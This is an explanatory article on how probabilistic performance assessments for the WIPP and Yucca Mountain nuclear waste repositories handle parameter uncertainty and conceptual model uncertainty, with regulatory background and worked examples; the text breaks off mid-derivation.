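# Conceptual model uncertainty and parameter uncertainty in probabilistic performance assessment

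## What a repository performance assessment is and where it is uncertain

A performance assessment is a probabilistic calculation of how much radioactivity an underground nuclear waste repository may release, or what radiation dose people nearby may receive from it, over the ten thousand to one million years after it closes. Because nobody can test a repository over such a span, assessors build linked computer models of the waste, its containers, the rock and the groundwater, and run them many times with different inputs. Regulators in the United States use the results to help decide whether a site may open.

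The results are uncertain partly because assessors know some of the input numbers only roughly. The models may also misrepresent what happens underground, and choosing the numbers more carefully does not fix that. Experts have disputed for decades how far a performance assessment can deal with this more fundamental uncertainty, mostly over two American sites, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico and Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

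### The two sites

WIPP is a mine in a thick bed of salt, 2,150 feet (655 metres) below the desert east of Carlsbad. *Regulatory Basis for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Performance* (Howard, Crawford and colleagues) traces the choice of salt to 1957, when the National Academy of Sciences judged it the most promising rock for disposal. The government then did years of research in an abandoned salt mine near Lyons, Kansas, but gave up the site because of features that earlier human activity had left in the ground nearby. It settled on New Mexico in the 1970s.

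The site takes transuranic waste from the nuclear weapons programme: clothing, rags, tools, sludge and soil contaminated with elements heavier than uranium, such as plutonium. The Department of Energy's *Supplement Analysis for the Proposed Action to Excavate and Use Additional Disposal* (2026) defines transuranic waste as containing more than 100 nanocuries per gram of alpha-emitting isotopes with half-lives over 20 years. The department applied for certification in October 1996, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) granted it in May 1998, and the first waste went underground in March 1999. Disposal stopped in February 2014, after a truck fire and then a chemical reaction in a container from Los Alamos National Laboratory that released some radioactivity. It resumed in January 2017.

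WIPP was about 46 percent full in August 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *WIPP Community Forum* (2026), and had just restarted shipments after hoist failures in May. In the same month the department extended the planned life of the site from 2033 to about 2083, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE plans to expand WIPP’s capacity and operational life* (2026). New Mexico could disrupt that plan. In early December 2026 it moved to revoke the site's hazardous waste permit, citing the federal failure to deal with deteriorating drums at Los Alamos, according to Scripps News' *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab pose* (2026). That dispute concerns waste still above ground at the laboratory, not the ten-thousand-year prediction for the salt. The EPA expected the next recertification application, which covers that prediction, by 26 November 2026.

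Yucca Mountain is a ridge of tuff, a rock formed from volcanic ash. The Department of Energy planned to put spent fuel from power reactors and other high-level waste there, in tunnels well above the water table. Water would therefore reach the waste by seeping down from the surface, and how it seeps became one of the central questions about the site.

*Backgrounder on Licensing Yucca Mountain*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), records that the department filed its application on 3 June 2008. The NRC has never ruled on the application. Its licensing boards admitted nearly 300 contentions, which are formal legal and technical challenges, before the NRC suspended the proceeding on 30 September 2011. A 2013 court ruling restarted the staff's technical review. In January 2015 the staff found that the application met the safety rules, except that the department lacked the required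 land and water rights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Yucca Mountain* (2015). The hearing never resumed, so the boards have not decided any of the admitted contentions, including those about the models.

Yucca Mountain remains the only site that Congress has authorized as a candidate for permanent disposal of such waste, but it has no funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). The Trump administration wants to move past Yucca Mountain and store waste in states that volunteer, Northey and Camacho reported in July in *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan* (2026).

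### From a list of processes to a dose

Rain falls on a mountain of cracked rock. Some of it seeps past the waste, picks up radioactive atoms and carries them down to groundwater that somebody later pumps up and drinks. Assessors quantify this process in several stages.

Assessors begin with a long list of features, events and processes, which covers anything about the site, the containers or the future that might affect the outcome. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical Criteria* for Yucca Mountain give examples of both helpful entries, such as sorption (the sticking of dissolved radioactive atoms to rock), and ones that may do harm, such as flow through fractures. Assessors then screen the list. They may drop a class of events with less than one chance in 10,000 of occurring over 10,000 years, and they need not study in detail a process whose omission would barely change the dose.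 They build scenarios from what remains, such as a future in which nothing disturbs the repository and another in which earthquakes shake it.

Next comes the conceptual model, the set of assumptions about which processes matter and how they are connected, before anyone puts numbers in. For the mountain it might be that water soaks slowly through the pores of the rock while the cracks stay dry. A mathematical model puts the assumptions into equations. For slow flow through pores the usual one is Darcy's law:

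q = K × i

Here q is the volume of water that crosses each square metre in a year, i is the gradient that drives the flow, and K is the hydraulic conductivity, the rock's permeability to water. A computer program solves the equation over a grid of thousands of cells.

Such a program is usually too slow to run for every sampled future, so assessors make an abstraction, a simplified version that can run inside the larger calculation. It may be just a precomputed table of travel times. The whole-system model then links the abstractions: water reaches a container, the container corrodes, the waste dissolves, the groundwater carries it away, and a person receives a dose.

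*Guidelines for Developing and Documenting Alternative Conceptual Models, Model Abstractions, and Parameter* (Rechard, McGregor and McCord, 2002) describes the Yucca Mountain model as a hierarchy, with separate departments responsible for the rock above the water table, the engineered barriers, the waste and the disruptive events. An assumption that one department makes at the conceptual stage passes into its equations, then into its abstraction, and finally into the dose, where it is hard to see. The 2008 assessment of Yucca Mountain had 392 uncertain inputs, but a reader can't tell from that count alone how many different conceptual models of water flow the assessment contained.

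### Chance, ignorance and the shape of the model

Assessors divide uncertainty into aleatory and epistemic. Helton and Sallaberry (2011), in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis*, define aleatory uncertainty as arising from inherent randomness in the system under study, and epistemic uncertainty as arising from a lack of knowledge about a quantity that the analysis assumes to have a fixed value.

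In the cracked mountain, uncertainty about the date of the next large earthquake, which might open new fractures, is aleatory. Uncertainty about the rock's permeability today is epistemic, because the permeability has some value but nobody has measured it everywhere. The classification depends on what the analysis assumes, and the same subject can involve both kinds of uncertainty. The Yucca Mountain assessors treated the occurrence of a volcanic event that cuts through the repository as a matter of chance, and the average frequency of such events as a fixed but unknown number. They kept the two kinds apart with a nested sampling scheme, which runs through many possible futures for each possible state of knowledge.

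There are two kinds of epistemic uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the value of a number inside a given model, such as the permeability of the rock. Conceptual model uncertainty, also known as structural uncertainty, is doubt about whether the model has the right structure, for example whether water soaks through the rock or runs down the fractures.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much can hang on this. Suppose 300 metres of rock separate the waste from the water table, and water fills a tenth of the rock's volume. For water draining straight down through evenly wet rock the gradient i is about 1, so q equals K. Let K be 10 millimetres a year. The time the water needs to get through is the thickness multiplied by the fraction of the volume that holds moving water, divided by the flow:

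t = 300 m × 0.1 ÷ 0.01 m per year = 3,000 years

If the permeability is uncertain and could be anywhere from a third of that value to three times it, the travel time ranges from 1,000 to 9,000 years. An assessor who samples the permeability ten thousand times will never get an answer outside that range.

Suppose instead that the same 10 millimetres a year runs down cracks, and that the water in the cracks takes up only a thousandth of the rock's volume:

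t = 300 m × 0.001 ÷ 0.01 m per year = 30 years

The soaking model could produce a travel time of 30 years only if the rock were a hundred times more permeable than the central value. The rock would then have to pass a metre of water a year, several times the rainfall at Yucca Mountain, so no sensible range for the permeability would include that value. The short travel time comes from a different assumption about where the water flows.

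Conceptual model uncertainty and parameter uncertainty are not always easy to separate. An assessor might assume that some water flows through the cracks and the rest through the pores, and treat the fraction in the cracks as an uncertain parameter. But the assessor must still decide how water moves between cracks and pores, which is an assumption about the conceptual model.

Helton and Sallaberry define epistemic uncertainty to include ignorance about which models are appropriate as well as about the models' parameters. Their formal set-up represents this uncertainty as a list of uncertain quantities, each with a probability distribution. A parameter such as permeability can be listed directly, but a rival model of how water moves can be included only if the assessor adds an input that switches between the models.

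### What the regulators require

The EPA regulates WIPP under Part 191 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, usually written 40 CFR 191. Its main test concerns the total release over 10,000 years. The rule has a table of allowed quantities for the different radioactive elements. If R stands for the total release as a multiple of the allowed amount, the Department of Energy must show that

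P(R > 1) < 1/10 and P(R > 10) < 1/1,000

On a graph, these are two points that the exceedance curve, which gives the probability of a release larger than each value, must stay below. The calculation must include the chance that people drill into the repository by accident. If nobody disturbs the site, two further limits apply for 10,000 years. No member of the public may receive more than 15 millirem a year, about a twentieth of the natural background dose in the United States, and groundwater must meet the federal drinking water standards. The dose limit at first covered only 1,000 years. A federal court sent the rule back to the EPA in 1987, partly because the agency had not explained why it chose that period, and in 1993 the EPA extended it to 10,000 years.

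The NRC's rule for Yucca Mountain, 10 CFR 63, limits the dose to 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem a year after that, out to one million years. The dose is calculated for a hypothetical person who lives and drinks water as people do in the nearby town of Amargosa Valley. Compliance depends on the arithmetic mean of the projected doses, whereas at WIPP it depends on the probability of large releases. The main calculation for Yucca Mountain excludes human intrusion because the commission judged that nobody can estimate its probability so far ahead. The commission instead requires a separate analysis of a single assumed intrusion.

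The Yucca Mountain rule also has a separate clause for each sort of epistemic doubt. Under 10 CFR 63.114(b) the department must account for uncertainty and variability in parameter values, and give the technical basis for the ranges and distributions it uses. Under 63.114(c) it must consider alternative conceptual models "consistent with available data and current scientific understanding" and evaluate their effects on the performance of the repository. (The commission renumbered these clauses in 2009 as 63.114(a)(2) and (a)(3), but much of the literature uses the old letters.)

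The clause that sets out the second duty does not specify how many rival models the department must consider or what weight each deserves, and it does not require that any of them enter the mean dose. In the current text, both duties apply to the first 10,000 years, and the commission accepts the same methods as sufficient for the remaining 990,000. Part 191 defines a performance assessment as an estimate of releases "considering the associated uncertainties", and that definition does not distinguish uncertainty about parameters from uncertainty about models.

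### Reasonable expectation and the safety case

Both agencies' rules set a standard of "reasonable expectation". The regulator must be satisfied, on the whole record, that the repository will comply, but does not require proof, which in the ordinary sense is "not to be had" over such periods. The EPA applied this standard most recently in August 2025, when it approved two new disposal panels at WIPP, as the American Nuclear Society's *EPA approves expanded waste storage at WIPP* (2025) reports.

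Under the standard, assessors may not leave out an important parameter simply because it is hard to pin down, and they should work with the full range of defensible values instead of only the extremes. The EPA warned against relying on bounding analyses, which assume the worst everywhere to show that the site still passes. In a passage that Rechard and colleagues reproduce, it said that where people do not fully understand the processes at work, the results of such analyses "may not be bounding at all". In the invented mountain, an assessor who took the highest permeability in the soaking model would report 1,000 years as the worst case, when the true figure might be 30.

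No calculation can settle the matter alone, so regulators also look at other things. The performance assessment is one part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For WIPP, the EPA also requires six "assurance" measures, which include monitoring after disposal, both natural and engineered barriers, and a design that would keep the waste removable for some time. At Yucca Mountain, the department would have to keep testing its assumptions against measurements until the site closed. The commission may also supplement the numbers with qualitative judgements, for instance about how diverse the barriers are.

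These other parts of the case are not fully independent of the calculation. The magnesium oxide that WIPP's operators pack around the waste helps to satisfy the requirement for engineered barriers, and it is also important in the performance assessment. The Yucca Mountain rule goes further and requires that the technical basis for each barrier's claimed capability be "based on and consistent with" the technical basis for the performance assessment. If the assessors have wrongly assumed that water soaks through the rock, their description of the rock as a barrier is wrong too. Measurements of water in the tunnels could still reveal the mistake if they are made before the repository closes.

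## How the calculation separates chance from lack of knowledge

The American assessors sampled chance events, such as the time of the next earthquake, separately from poorly known quantities, such as the permeability of the rock. An assessor could instead draw both at random in every run and pool the results. Jon Helton, a mathematician at Arizona State University, and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, which ran the calculations for the Department of Energy, set out the method of separate sampling in a series of papers on WIPP and Yucca Mountain.

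### Three questions and a fourth

The method grew out of reactor safety. In 1981 Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick defined risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Helton, Hansen and Sallaberry (2011), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis in performance assessment*, write the answer as a list of triples:

(Sᵢ, pᵢ, cᵢ) for i = 1, 2, …, n

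Here Sᵢ is a group of similar futures, pᵢ is its probability and cᵢ represents its consequences. The groups must not overlap, and together they must contain every future that matters to the risk. For a salt repository, the groups might be futures with no boreholes drilled into it, one borehole, and two or more boreholes.

An assessor must also ask how uncertain those three answers are. In a 1990 article in *Science*, the nuclear engineer George Apostolakis separated the uncertainty inside a physical model from the uncertainty about the model's parameters and assumptions. Critics had already faulted the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of accidents at nuclear power stations, for describing its uncertainty badly. According to *Conceptual Structure of the 1996 Performance Assessment*, by Helton, Anderson and colleagues, the NRC responded with a new assessment that kept the two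 kinds of uncertainty apart.

Helton's version turns the four questions into three mathematical objects, two of which are probability spaces. A probability space consists of a set of possibilities, a collection of its subsets, and a rule that gives each subset in the collection a probability.

Each element, a, of the space for aleatory uncertainty is one complete future history of the site, such as a list of every earthquake with its date and size. Each element, e, of the space for epistemic uncertainty is a set of input values, one for every quantity that the assessor treats as fixed but unknown. The third object is a function, f(t | a, e), which predicts how the repository behaves at time t if future a occurs and the values in e are correct.

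The values in e split into two parts, e = (c, m). Those in c, such as the average number of volcanic events in a million years, affect how likely each future is. Those in m, such as the permeability of the rock, go into the physical models and affect what happens in each future.

### The two loops

Nobody can solve the resulting integrals by hand, so assessors approximate them by sampling in two nested loops. Each pass of the outer loop picks a set of input values, e. The inner loop holds those values fixed while it draws many futures and calculates the consequences of each.

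Suppose f gives a dose, D. For one set of input values, the expected dose over chance is

E[D(t) | e] = ∫ D(t | a, m) p(a | c) da

where the integral runs over all futures and p(a | c) is their probability density. With N randomly drawn futures this is just the average of the N doses. The outer loop then averages over what the assessors do not know:

mean dose at time t = ∫ E[D(t) | e] p(e) de ≈ (1/K) × Σ E[D(t) | eₖ]

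where K is the number of sets of input values. If the regulator wants an exceedance curve instead, the inner loop counts. For each size of release r, it finds the share of the sampled futures in which the release is larger than r. Each set of input values produces its own curve.

Drawing a future is simple when events strike at random at a steady rate λ. The computer picks a number u between 0 and 1 and solves

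u = 1 − exp(−λt)

for t, the time until the next event. At a rate of 0.00294 boreholes a year, which is the rate WIPP's assessors used for most of the 10,000 years, u = 0.5 gives a wait of 236 years. The computer repeats this until it passes the year 10,000.

The outer loop uses Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws evenly over each input's distribution. For five draws of two inputs, permeability and solubility, the computer divides each input's distribution into five intervals of equal probability and draws one value from each. It then pairs the five permeabilities with the five solubilities at random, using every value once. Five ordinary random draws of permeability would leave at least one of its intervals empty about 96 percent of the time.

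The two loops use different methods because they serve different purposes. Helton, Davis and Johnson explain in *Characterization of Stochastic Uncertainty in the 1996 Performance Assessment* that the inner loop at WIPP had to estimate probabilities as small as one in 1,000, because the EPA's limit on very large releases is set at that probability. This required 10,000 random futures per curve. The outer loop only has to show where the results probably lie, and a 90th or 95th percentile is usually enough. In their experience, Latin hypercube samples of 50 to 200 give stable estimates of these percentiles.

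The outer loop also depends on the distributions chosen for its inputs. Mishra (2002), in *Assigning probability distributions to input parameters of performance assessment models*, describes three ways to get them: fitting a curve to measurements, asking for expert judgement, or updating an earlier belief with new data. The distributions can be crude. In one Swedish assessment, most inputs had only two values, a "reasonable" one with probability 0.9 and a "pessimistic" one with probability 0.1.

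### Two curves and their average

A small example with invented numbers shows why the calculation uses two loops. Suppose people drill into a salt repository at random, on average 1.5 times in 10,000 years. Every hole brings up the same amount of waste, but that amount depends on how well the buried waste holds together, which nobody knows. Each hole releases 0.1 of the amount the EPA allows if the waste is strong, and 0.4 if it is weak. The assessor thinks the two equally likely.

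The number of holes is a matter of chance, and the strength of the waste is a matter of ignorance. There are two sets of input values, so there are two exceedance curves:

| Release, as a multiple of the allowed amount | Probability of exceeding it, strong waste | Probability of exceeding it, weak waste | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.777 |
| 0.3 | 0.066 | 0.777 | 0.421 |
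| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.442 | 0.223 |
| 1 | less than 0.000001 | 0.191 | 0.096 |
| 1.5 | practically 0 | 0.066 | 0.033 |

The site easily meets the EPA's limit of 0.1 on the probability of exceeding the allowed amount if the waste is strong, but fails by a wide margin if the waste is weak, because three holes are then enough to exceed that amount. The average probability is 0.096, just under the limit.

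The average alone does not distinguish this site from one where every plausible set of inputs gives 0.096. At that other site, the remaining uncertainty is all chance and no research would change the verdict, whereas here a single test of the waste could show whether the site passes or fails. An assessor who sampled the waste strength and the boreholes together in one loop would get only the right-hand column. Helton and colleagues write that when analysts mix the two kinds of uncertainty, the likelihood of harmful events and the confidence in the estimates "become commingled".

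The Yucca Mountain rule keeps even less of the information, because it uses expected doses. In the invented case, the expected release is 0.15 of the allowed amount if the waste is strong and 0.6 if it is weak. Averaging those gives 0.375, which is not the expected release for either kind of waste.

The EPA's rule for WIPP requires the application to display the full range of exceedance curves and to show, with 95 percent statistical confidence, that the mean curve meets the limits (reproduced in Helton, 1996, *Computational Structure of a Performance Assessment Involving Stochastic and Subjective Uncertainty*). That confidence concerns the sampling error in the mean, so an assessor can increase it by running more samples. The invented site could therefore satisfy the test on the mean even though the assessor thinks the waste is as likely to be weak as not.

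### WIPP in 1996

After screening the list of possible disruptions, WIPP's assessors kept only two. One was deep drilling for resources such as oil and gas. The other was mining for potash, a potassium salt, which the EPA's rule obliged them to include. A future at WIPP was therefore a list of boreholes, with several facts about each, and a date for the mining. Helton and colleagues give the probabilities:

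| What a future specifies | How the 1996 assessment drew it |
|---|---|
| When people drill | Never in the first 100 years; 0.0000294 holes a year until year 700; then 0.00294 a year |
| Where they drill | 144 equally likely points inside the area that a bank of earth would mark |
| Whether the hole enters the excavated area | Probability 0.209 |
| Whether it hits pressurized brine below the repository | Probability 0.08 |
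| How the drillers plug the hole | One continuous plug 0.02; two plugs 0.68; three plugs 0.30 |
| Which waste the hole meets in the excavated area | Waste that workers can handle directly 0.88; waste that needs remote handling 0.12 |
| When mining takes place | Never in the first 100 years; 1 chance in 1,000,000 a year until year 700; then 1 in 10,000 a year |

These rates imply about 27 boreholes in the marked area over 10,000 years, of which five or six would enter the excavated part. The numbers are this high mostly because the EPA required the assessors to assume that deep drilling would continue at the rate seen in the surrounding basin over the past century. *Summary Discussion of the 1996 Performance Assessment*, by Helton, Anderson and colleagues, calls this requirement conservative, meaning that it makes the results look worse than the analysts believe they should.

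The outer loop sampled 57 uncertain inputs, including the permeability of an old borehole, which ranged over a factor of 1,000. This input shows why the assessors preferred sampling to picking the worst value. A leaky borehole lets more contaminated brine escape over the centuries but reduces the release when a later driller breaks into the repository, so no single value is the worst case for both.

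The EPA also wanted enough curves to give a 95 percent chance that the highest one lies above the 99th percentile of all possible curves. For n random draws that means

1 − 0.99ⁿ > 0.95

which takes about 300. The assessors ran three separate Latin hypercube samples of 100 and compared the three mean curves to estimate the sampling error. With 10,000 futures for each of the 300 sets of inputs, the assessment used three million futures.

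The assessors ran their main program for gas and brine flow on six representative futures for each set of inputs, instead of running the full physical models three million times. One future had no drilling, four had a single borehole at 350 or 1,000 years, with or without brine beneath it, and the last had two boreholes. The assessors then constructed the releases for the other futures from these runs and from similar runs of other programs.

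The 300 curves all fell well inside the EPA's limits, and the three samples gave nearly identical means. Most of the release came from cuttings, the material that a drill bit carries to the surface. For some sets of inputs, spallings, the waste that escaping gas blows into the hole, also contributed substantially. The most important inputs were the strength of the waste and a flag for gas generation by microbes.

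Groundwater carried no radioactivity to the site's boundary in any run, even for the few sets of inputs where more radioactivity entered the Culebra, a layer of dolomite above the salt, than came up the boreholes directly. That result depends on the assessors' model of how water and dissolved atoms move through the Culebra.

The margin is impressive, but the spread of the curves omits some uncertainty. All 57 uncertain inputs belonged to the physical models, and none described chance events, although Helton and colleagues note that the method would have allowed it. All 300 curves therefore used the same drilling rate and the same 0.08 probability of hitting brine, so the 90th percentile does not include uncertainty about either.

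### Yucca Mountain in 2008

At Yucca Mountain, where the main calculation leaves out human intrusion, the 2008 assessment grouped futures into scenario classes according to what goes wrong:

- containers fail early because of undetected defects
- drip shields, the covers that keep water off the containers, fail early for the same reason
- molten rock rises into the tunnels
- a volcano erupts through the repository
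- an earthquake shakes the repository
- a fault moves and damages some of the containers

A further class, the nominal one, has no disruptions.

These classes overlap, since one future can contain both an earthquake and an eruption. The assessors still calculated the dose from each class separately and added the results:

E[D(t) | e] ≈ nominal dose + the sum of the expected extra doses from each kind of disruption

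The sum is accurate only if the disruptions do not make each other's effects much worse. The assessors assumed this because adding separate results is far easier than integrating over every combination of disruptions, and they gave reasons to think it was true.

The calculation still took a lot of computing. To find the dose from shaking in the first 20,000 years, the assessors ran the linked models for earthquakes at six dates, with five levels of damage at each, and interpolated between the results, as Helton and Sallaberry describe. That meant 30 runs for each of the 300 sets of inputs, or 9,000 runs for one scenario class.

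Some of the 392 uncertain inputs described chance events, unlike at WIPP. The frequency of a volcanic event that cuts through the repository ranged from zero to about one in 1.3 million a year, and each set of inputs had its own value. For earthquakes, the assessors used a single average curve for how often shaking of each strength occurs. The 300 results therefore include sampled damage from shaking but not the uncertainty about its frequency, which the assessors examined in a separate analysis. Helton and colleagues report that shaking was the main source of the expected dose over the first 20,000 years, with molten rock second, and that these were also the two main sources over a million years. The most influential input in the first 20,000 years was the stress at which the containers' metal starts to crack.

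The assessment produced 300 curves of expected dose over time. The average of these curves at each date is the mean dose, which the rule limits to 15 millirem a year at first and 100 later. NRC staff accepted the department's case.

The regulators changed which summary of the 300 curves had to meet the dose limit. While the assessors were designing the calculation, the proposed limit after 10,000 years was 350 millirem, and it applied to the median dose. The EPA's final rule, in the Federal Register (2008), lowered the limit to 100 millirem and applied it to the mean. A few very high curves can raise the mean a great deal while the median hardly moves. The assessors had prepared for a change and calculated both the mean and the median.

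Sandia later repeated the uncertainty analyses on a new group of computers to check that the calculation was repeatable, and reproduced the original results (Hadgu and Appel, 2016, *Reproduction of the Yucca Mountain Project TSPA-LA Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses*). The repeat used the same model, so it did not test whether the model describes the mountain correctly.

### Where the line between chance and ignorance falls

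People disagree about what the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty refers to. Helton, Anderson and colleagues, in *Uncertainty Analysis in the 1996 Performance Assessment*, call aleatory uncertainty "a property of the system itself" and epistemic uncertainty a property of the analysts, which makes the distinction sound like a fact about the world. Apostolakis defended the subjective theory of probability, in which every probability expresses someone's degree of belief. On that theory, the date of a future borehole and the permeability of the rock are both just unknown quantities, and the distinction between them is a decision about how to organize the calculation.

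In both assessments, the assessors treated as chance some facts that fit the subjective view better. Whether pressurized brine lies beneath a given spot at WIPP is already fixed, and the assessors could treat it as chance only because they did not know where drilling would occur. Similarly, a container at Yucca Mountain either has a defect when the repository closes or does not, yet the assessors drew the number of defective containers at random along with the earthquakes. Helton and colleagues say that WIPP's assessors could have added climate change to the chance events if they had thought it important enough.

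Chance and lack of knowledge do differ at the extremes. Engineers can test a sample of rock this year, but no research will reveal when a company in the year 6000 will decide to drill. Keeping the two apart is useful in practice because it shows where more research might help, but the analyst still has to choose how to classify the cases in between.

Treating an uncertainty as chance rather than lack of knowledge doesn't change the average, but it changes how uncertain the result looks. If the assessor in the invented case also treats the strength of the waste as chance and draws a new value for each future, the calculation produces one curve instead of two, identical to the average in the right-hand column. The site now seems to pass with no spread, though nobody has learned anything about the waste. To interpret a 90th percentile, a reader therefore has to check which uncertainties the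 assessors put in the outer loop.

### What stays the same in every run

Wherever the analyst draws the line between chance and lack of knowledge, sampling changes only a and e. The function f is a single system of linked models, used for every future and every set of inputs. Both assessments had inputs that selected between alternatives for some parts of f, but the rest of f was the same in every run. In the Yucca Mountain assessment, for example, the climate changed at 10,000 years in all 300 sets of inputs.

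Mishra writes that the spread in the outcomes "quantifies the uncertainty in the predicted behavior of the system". This holds only if f has the right structure. After the 1996 assessment of WIPP, reviewers concluded that its model of spallings probably overestimated the releases. All 300 curves relied on that model, so comparing the three samples, which agreed closely, could not have revealed the problem.

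Helton and his co-authors do not deny this. Some critics objected to the use of Monte Carlo sampling, and Helton and colleagues replied that it is only a way to approximate an integral. They wrote that anyone with concerns should instead examine the function being integrated or the probability space.

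## Why sampling parameters does not cover doubt about the model

The best-known critics of performance assessment object to the function f. Konikow and Ewing (1999) expressed their doubt in the title of a two-page article, *Is a probabilistic performance assessment enough?* Leonard Konikow was a hydrologist at the US Geological Survey, and Rodney Ewing, a geologist then at the University of Michigan, reviewed the assessments of both WIPP and Yucca Mountain. In *Standards & Regulations for the Geologic Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2011), written for a federal commission on nuclear waste, Ewing concluded that an assessment is not enough by itself to show that a site is safe, partly because it generally "does not adequately address the issue of conceptual model uncertainty".

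The critics' argument has four steps:

1. Every run of an assessment uses the same model structure.
2. Modellers can often calibrate a wrong structure, which means adjusting its parameters until it fits the measurements.
3. A good fit therefore does not show that the structure is right.
4. The spread of the results therefore shows only how uncertain the answer would be if the structure were right, and more runs cannot widen it to take in other structures.

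### One structure in every run

Roger Wilmot, a consultant to Sweden's nuclear regulators, set out the mathematics of sampling for them. Wilmot (2003), in *Development of a Quantitative Framework for Regulatory Risk Assessments*, writes the output of any assessment as y = f(x₁, x₂, …), and gives an approximate formula for its variance, the square of the standard deviation:

Var[y] ≈ (∂y/∂x₁)² Var[x₁] + (∂y/∂x₂)² Var[x₂] + …

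Each ∂y/∂x is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes. Every term contains the variance of an input, and no term represents doubt about the model f. An assessor who knew all the inputs exactly would calculate a spread of zero, even if f were wrong. Monte Carlo sampling has the same limit. Going from 300 runs to 30,000 makes the estimate of the mean ten times more precise but does not change the underlying spread.

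A prediction that rests on an unexamined assumption may be "biased by an unknown amount", according to the *Uncertainty* help page for PEST, a program that calibrates groundwater models.

An assessor might reply that a wide range for a parameter can cover some of the doubt about the model's structure. In the invented mountain, moving water filled a tenth of the rock in the soaking model and a thousandth in the crack model. The assessor could keep one model and sample that fraction between the two values. The travel times would then range from 30 to 3,000 years.

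This works up to a point, but the assessor has implicitly chosen a weight for the crack model. If every value of the fraction is equally likely, about 2 percent of the runs give a travel time under 100 years, compared with 26 percent if every order of magnitude is equally likely. Both distributions look like neutral ways to express ignorance. Most of the runs also describe a mountain between the two models, which may not match what anyone believes. Cracks also differ from pores in other ways, such as how much rock surface the radioactive atoms can stick to, so the assessor would have to change several inputs together.

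Some rival models differ in ways that no range of parameter values can cover. In the Department of Energy's model of a failed waste container at Yucca Mountain, moving water and diffusion both carry radioactive atoms outward. Walton, Woocay and colleagues (2008), in *Conceptual Model and Controls on Radionuclide Release at Yucca Mountain*, a report for the county that contains the mountain, proposed that the water would usually flow inward. The waste stays slightly warm for more than a million years. Its heat evaporates water at the hottest spots, and the surrounding rubble draws in more to replace it, the way a towel draws water from a basin. Atoms can then escape only by diffusing against the flow.

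Walton and colleagues compare the two movements with the Péclet number:

Pe = V × L ÷ D

V is the speed of the water (negative when it flows inward), L is the size of the region, and D measures how fast atoms diffuse. When Pe is below −1, the atoms collect at the hot spots instead of leaving. For rubble as dry as the crushed rock under the containers, the calculated Pe stays below −1 for over a million years. That makes the site look safer, except where water drips directly onto the waste. The calculation is optimistic in assuming that all the heat goes into evaporation, and Walton and colleagues note that dissolved salts could slow the process. Even so, sampling a wider range of outward flow speeds would still leave out the possibility of inward flow.

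### Fitting the wrong model to the data

The groundwater hydrologist John Bredehoeft argued that measurements often fail to rule out wrong model structures. "A wrong or incomplete conceptual model can often be adequately calibrated", he wrote in *From Models to Performance Assessment* (2003). If the only measurement from the invented mountain is that 10 millimetres of water a year drain out at the bottom, the soaking model and the crack model both fit it perfectly, yet their travel times differ by a factor of 100.

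Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, had already used case histories to show that calibration does not lead to a unique answer. One concerned bedded salt in New Mexico, the kind of rock that holds WIPP. Later, Carrera and Pool (2014), in *Addressing Conceptual Model Uncertainty in the Evaluation of Model Prediction Errors*, compared two kinds of model of the aquifer at Mar del Plata in Argentina, for which engineers have nearly a century of data. One kind divides the aquifer into zones according to its geology, and the other fills in its properties statistically. Both fitted the data about equally well, but the geological models predicted much better. Carrera and Pool also found that the statistical method tends to generate versions of the aquifer that are too close to the most likely one, so their spread understates the error.

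Calibration sometimes exposes a bad structure. A 2008 conference talk, *Isn't the Calibration of an Interpretive Ground Water Model the Testing*, argued that modellers who find a result unreasonable often change the model's structure as well as its numbers, and so test a series of conceptual models. That weakens the second step of the critics' argument, although that step claims only that wrong models can often be made to fit. But a modeller who has tried several structures usually keeps one and bases the uncertainty analysis on it, so the spread of results doesn't reflect other structures that fitted nearly as well.

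Bredehoeft borrows a rule of thumb from petroleum engineers that a model matching ten years of history can predict about the next ten years with reasonable confidence. A repository assessment covers at least a thousand times as long, so Bredehoeft proposed observing a repository for perhaps 300 to 1,000 years before closing it. Under the rule of thumb, even 1,000 years of observation would support only 1,000 years of prediction, a tenth of the period that the EPA's regulation for WIPP covers. The rule of thumb is also rough, because it makes no distinction between a slow, steady process, which people may be able to extrapolate a long way, and one that could change abruptly.

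A repository assessment also links many models, and Bredehoeft argued that a cascade of models multiplies the uncertainty of each. If 20 linked models each have a 95 percent chance of being good enough, and their faults are independent, the chance that all 20 are good enough is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The danger is somewhat smaller than this figure suggests, since a fault in a minor part of the system may hardly change the dose. One fault can also hide another. Ewing gives the example of an optimistic assumption about how long the containers last, which makes the durability of the waste inside seem unimportant.

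Engineers use similar chains of models for nuclear reactors, but they can correct these models as reactors run and sometimes fail. Ewing (2003), in *Performance Assessments of Geologic Repositories for High-Level Nuclear Waste*, pointed out that repositories offer little such experience. A 2004 paper of the same title adds that tightly linked processes may produce behaviour that nobody can predict from the separate parts. These are reasons to expect errors in the models' structure, but they don't show how large those errors are.

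### Two models and one mean dose

An invented example shows how large the missing uncertainty can be. An assessor has two models of a site. The expected dose varies with the uncertain inputs in each:

- Model A gives a mean of 1 millirem a year, with a standard deviation of 0.3.
- Model B gives a mean of 50 millirem a year, with a standard deviation of 10.

The assessor thinks A is probably right and gives B a weight of only 0.1. The limit is 15 millirem, as in the first 10,000 years at Yucca Mountain. The overall mean is

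0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9

so the site passes. But if B is right, the dose is almost certain to be above 15, because the limit lies 3.5 standard deviations below B's mean. If A is right, a dose above 15 is practically impossible. The chance of exceeding the limit is therefore about one in ten.

The law of total variance divides the uncertainty into a part inside the models and a part between them. With D for the dose and M for the choice of model, it is

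Var(D) = E[Var(D | M)] + Var(E[D | M])

The average variance inside the models is

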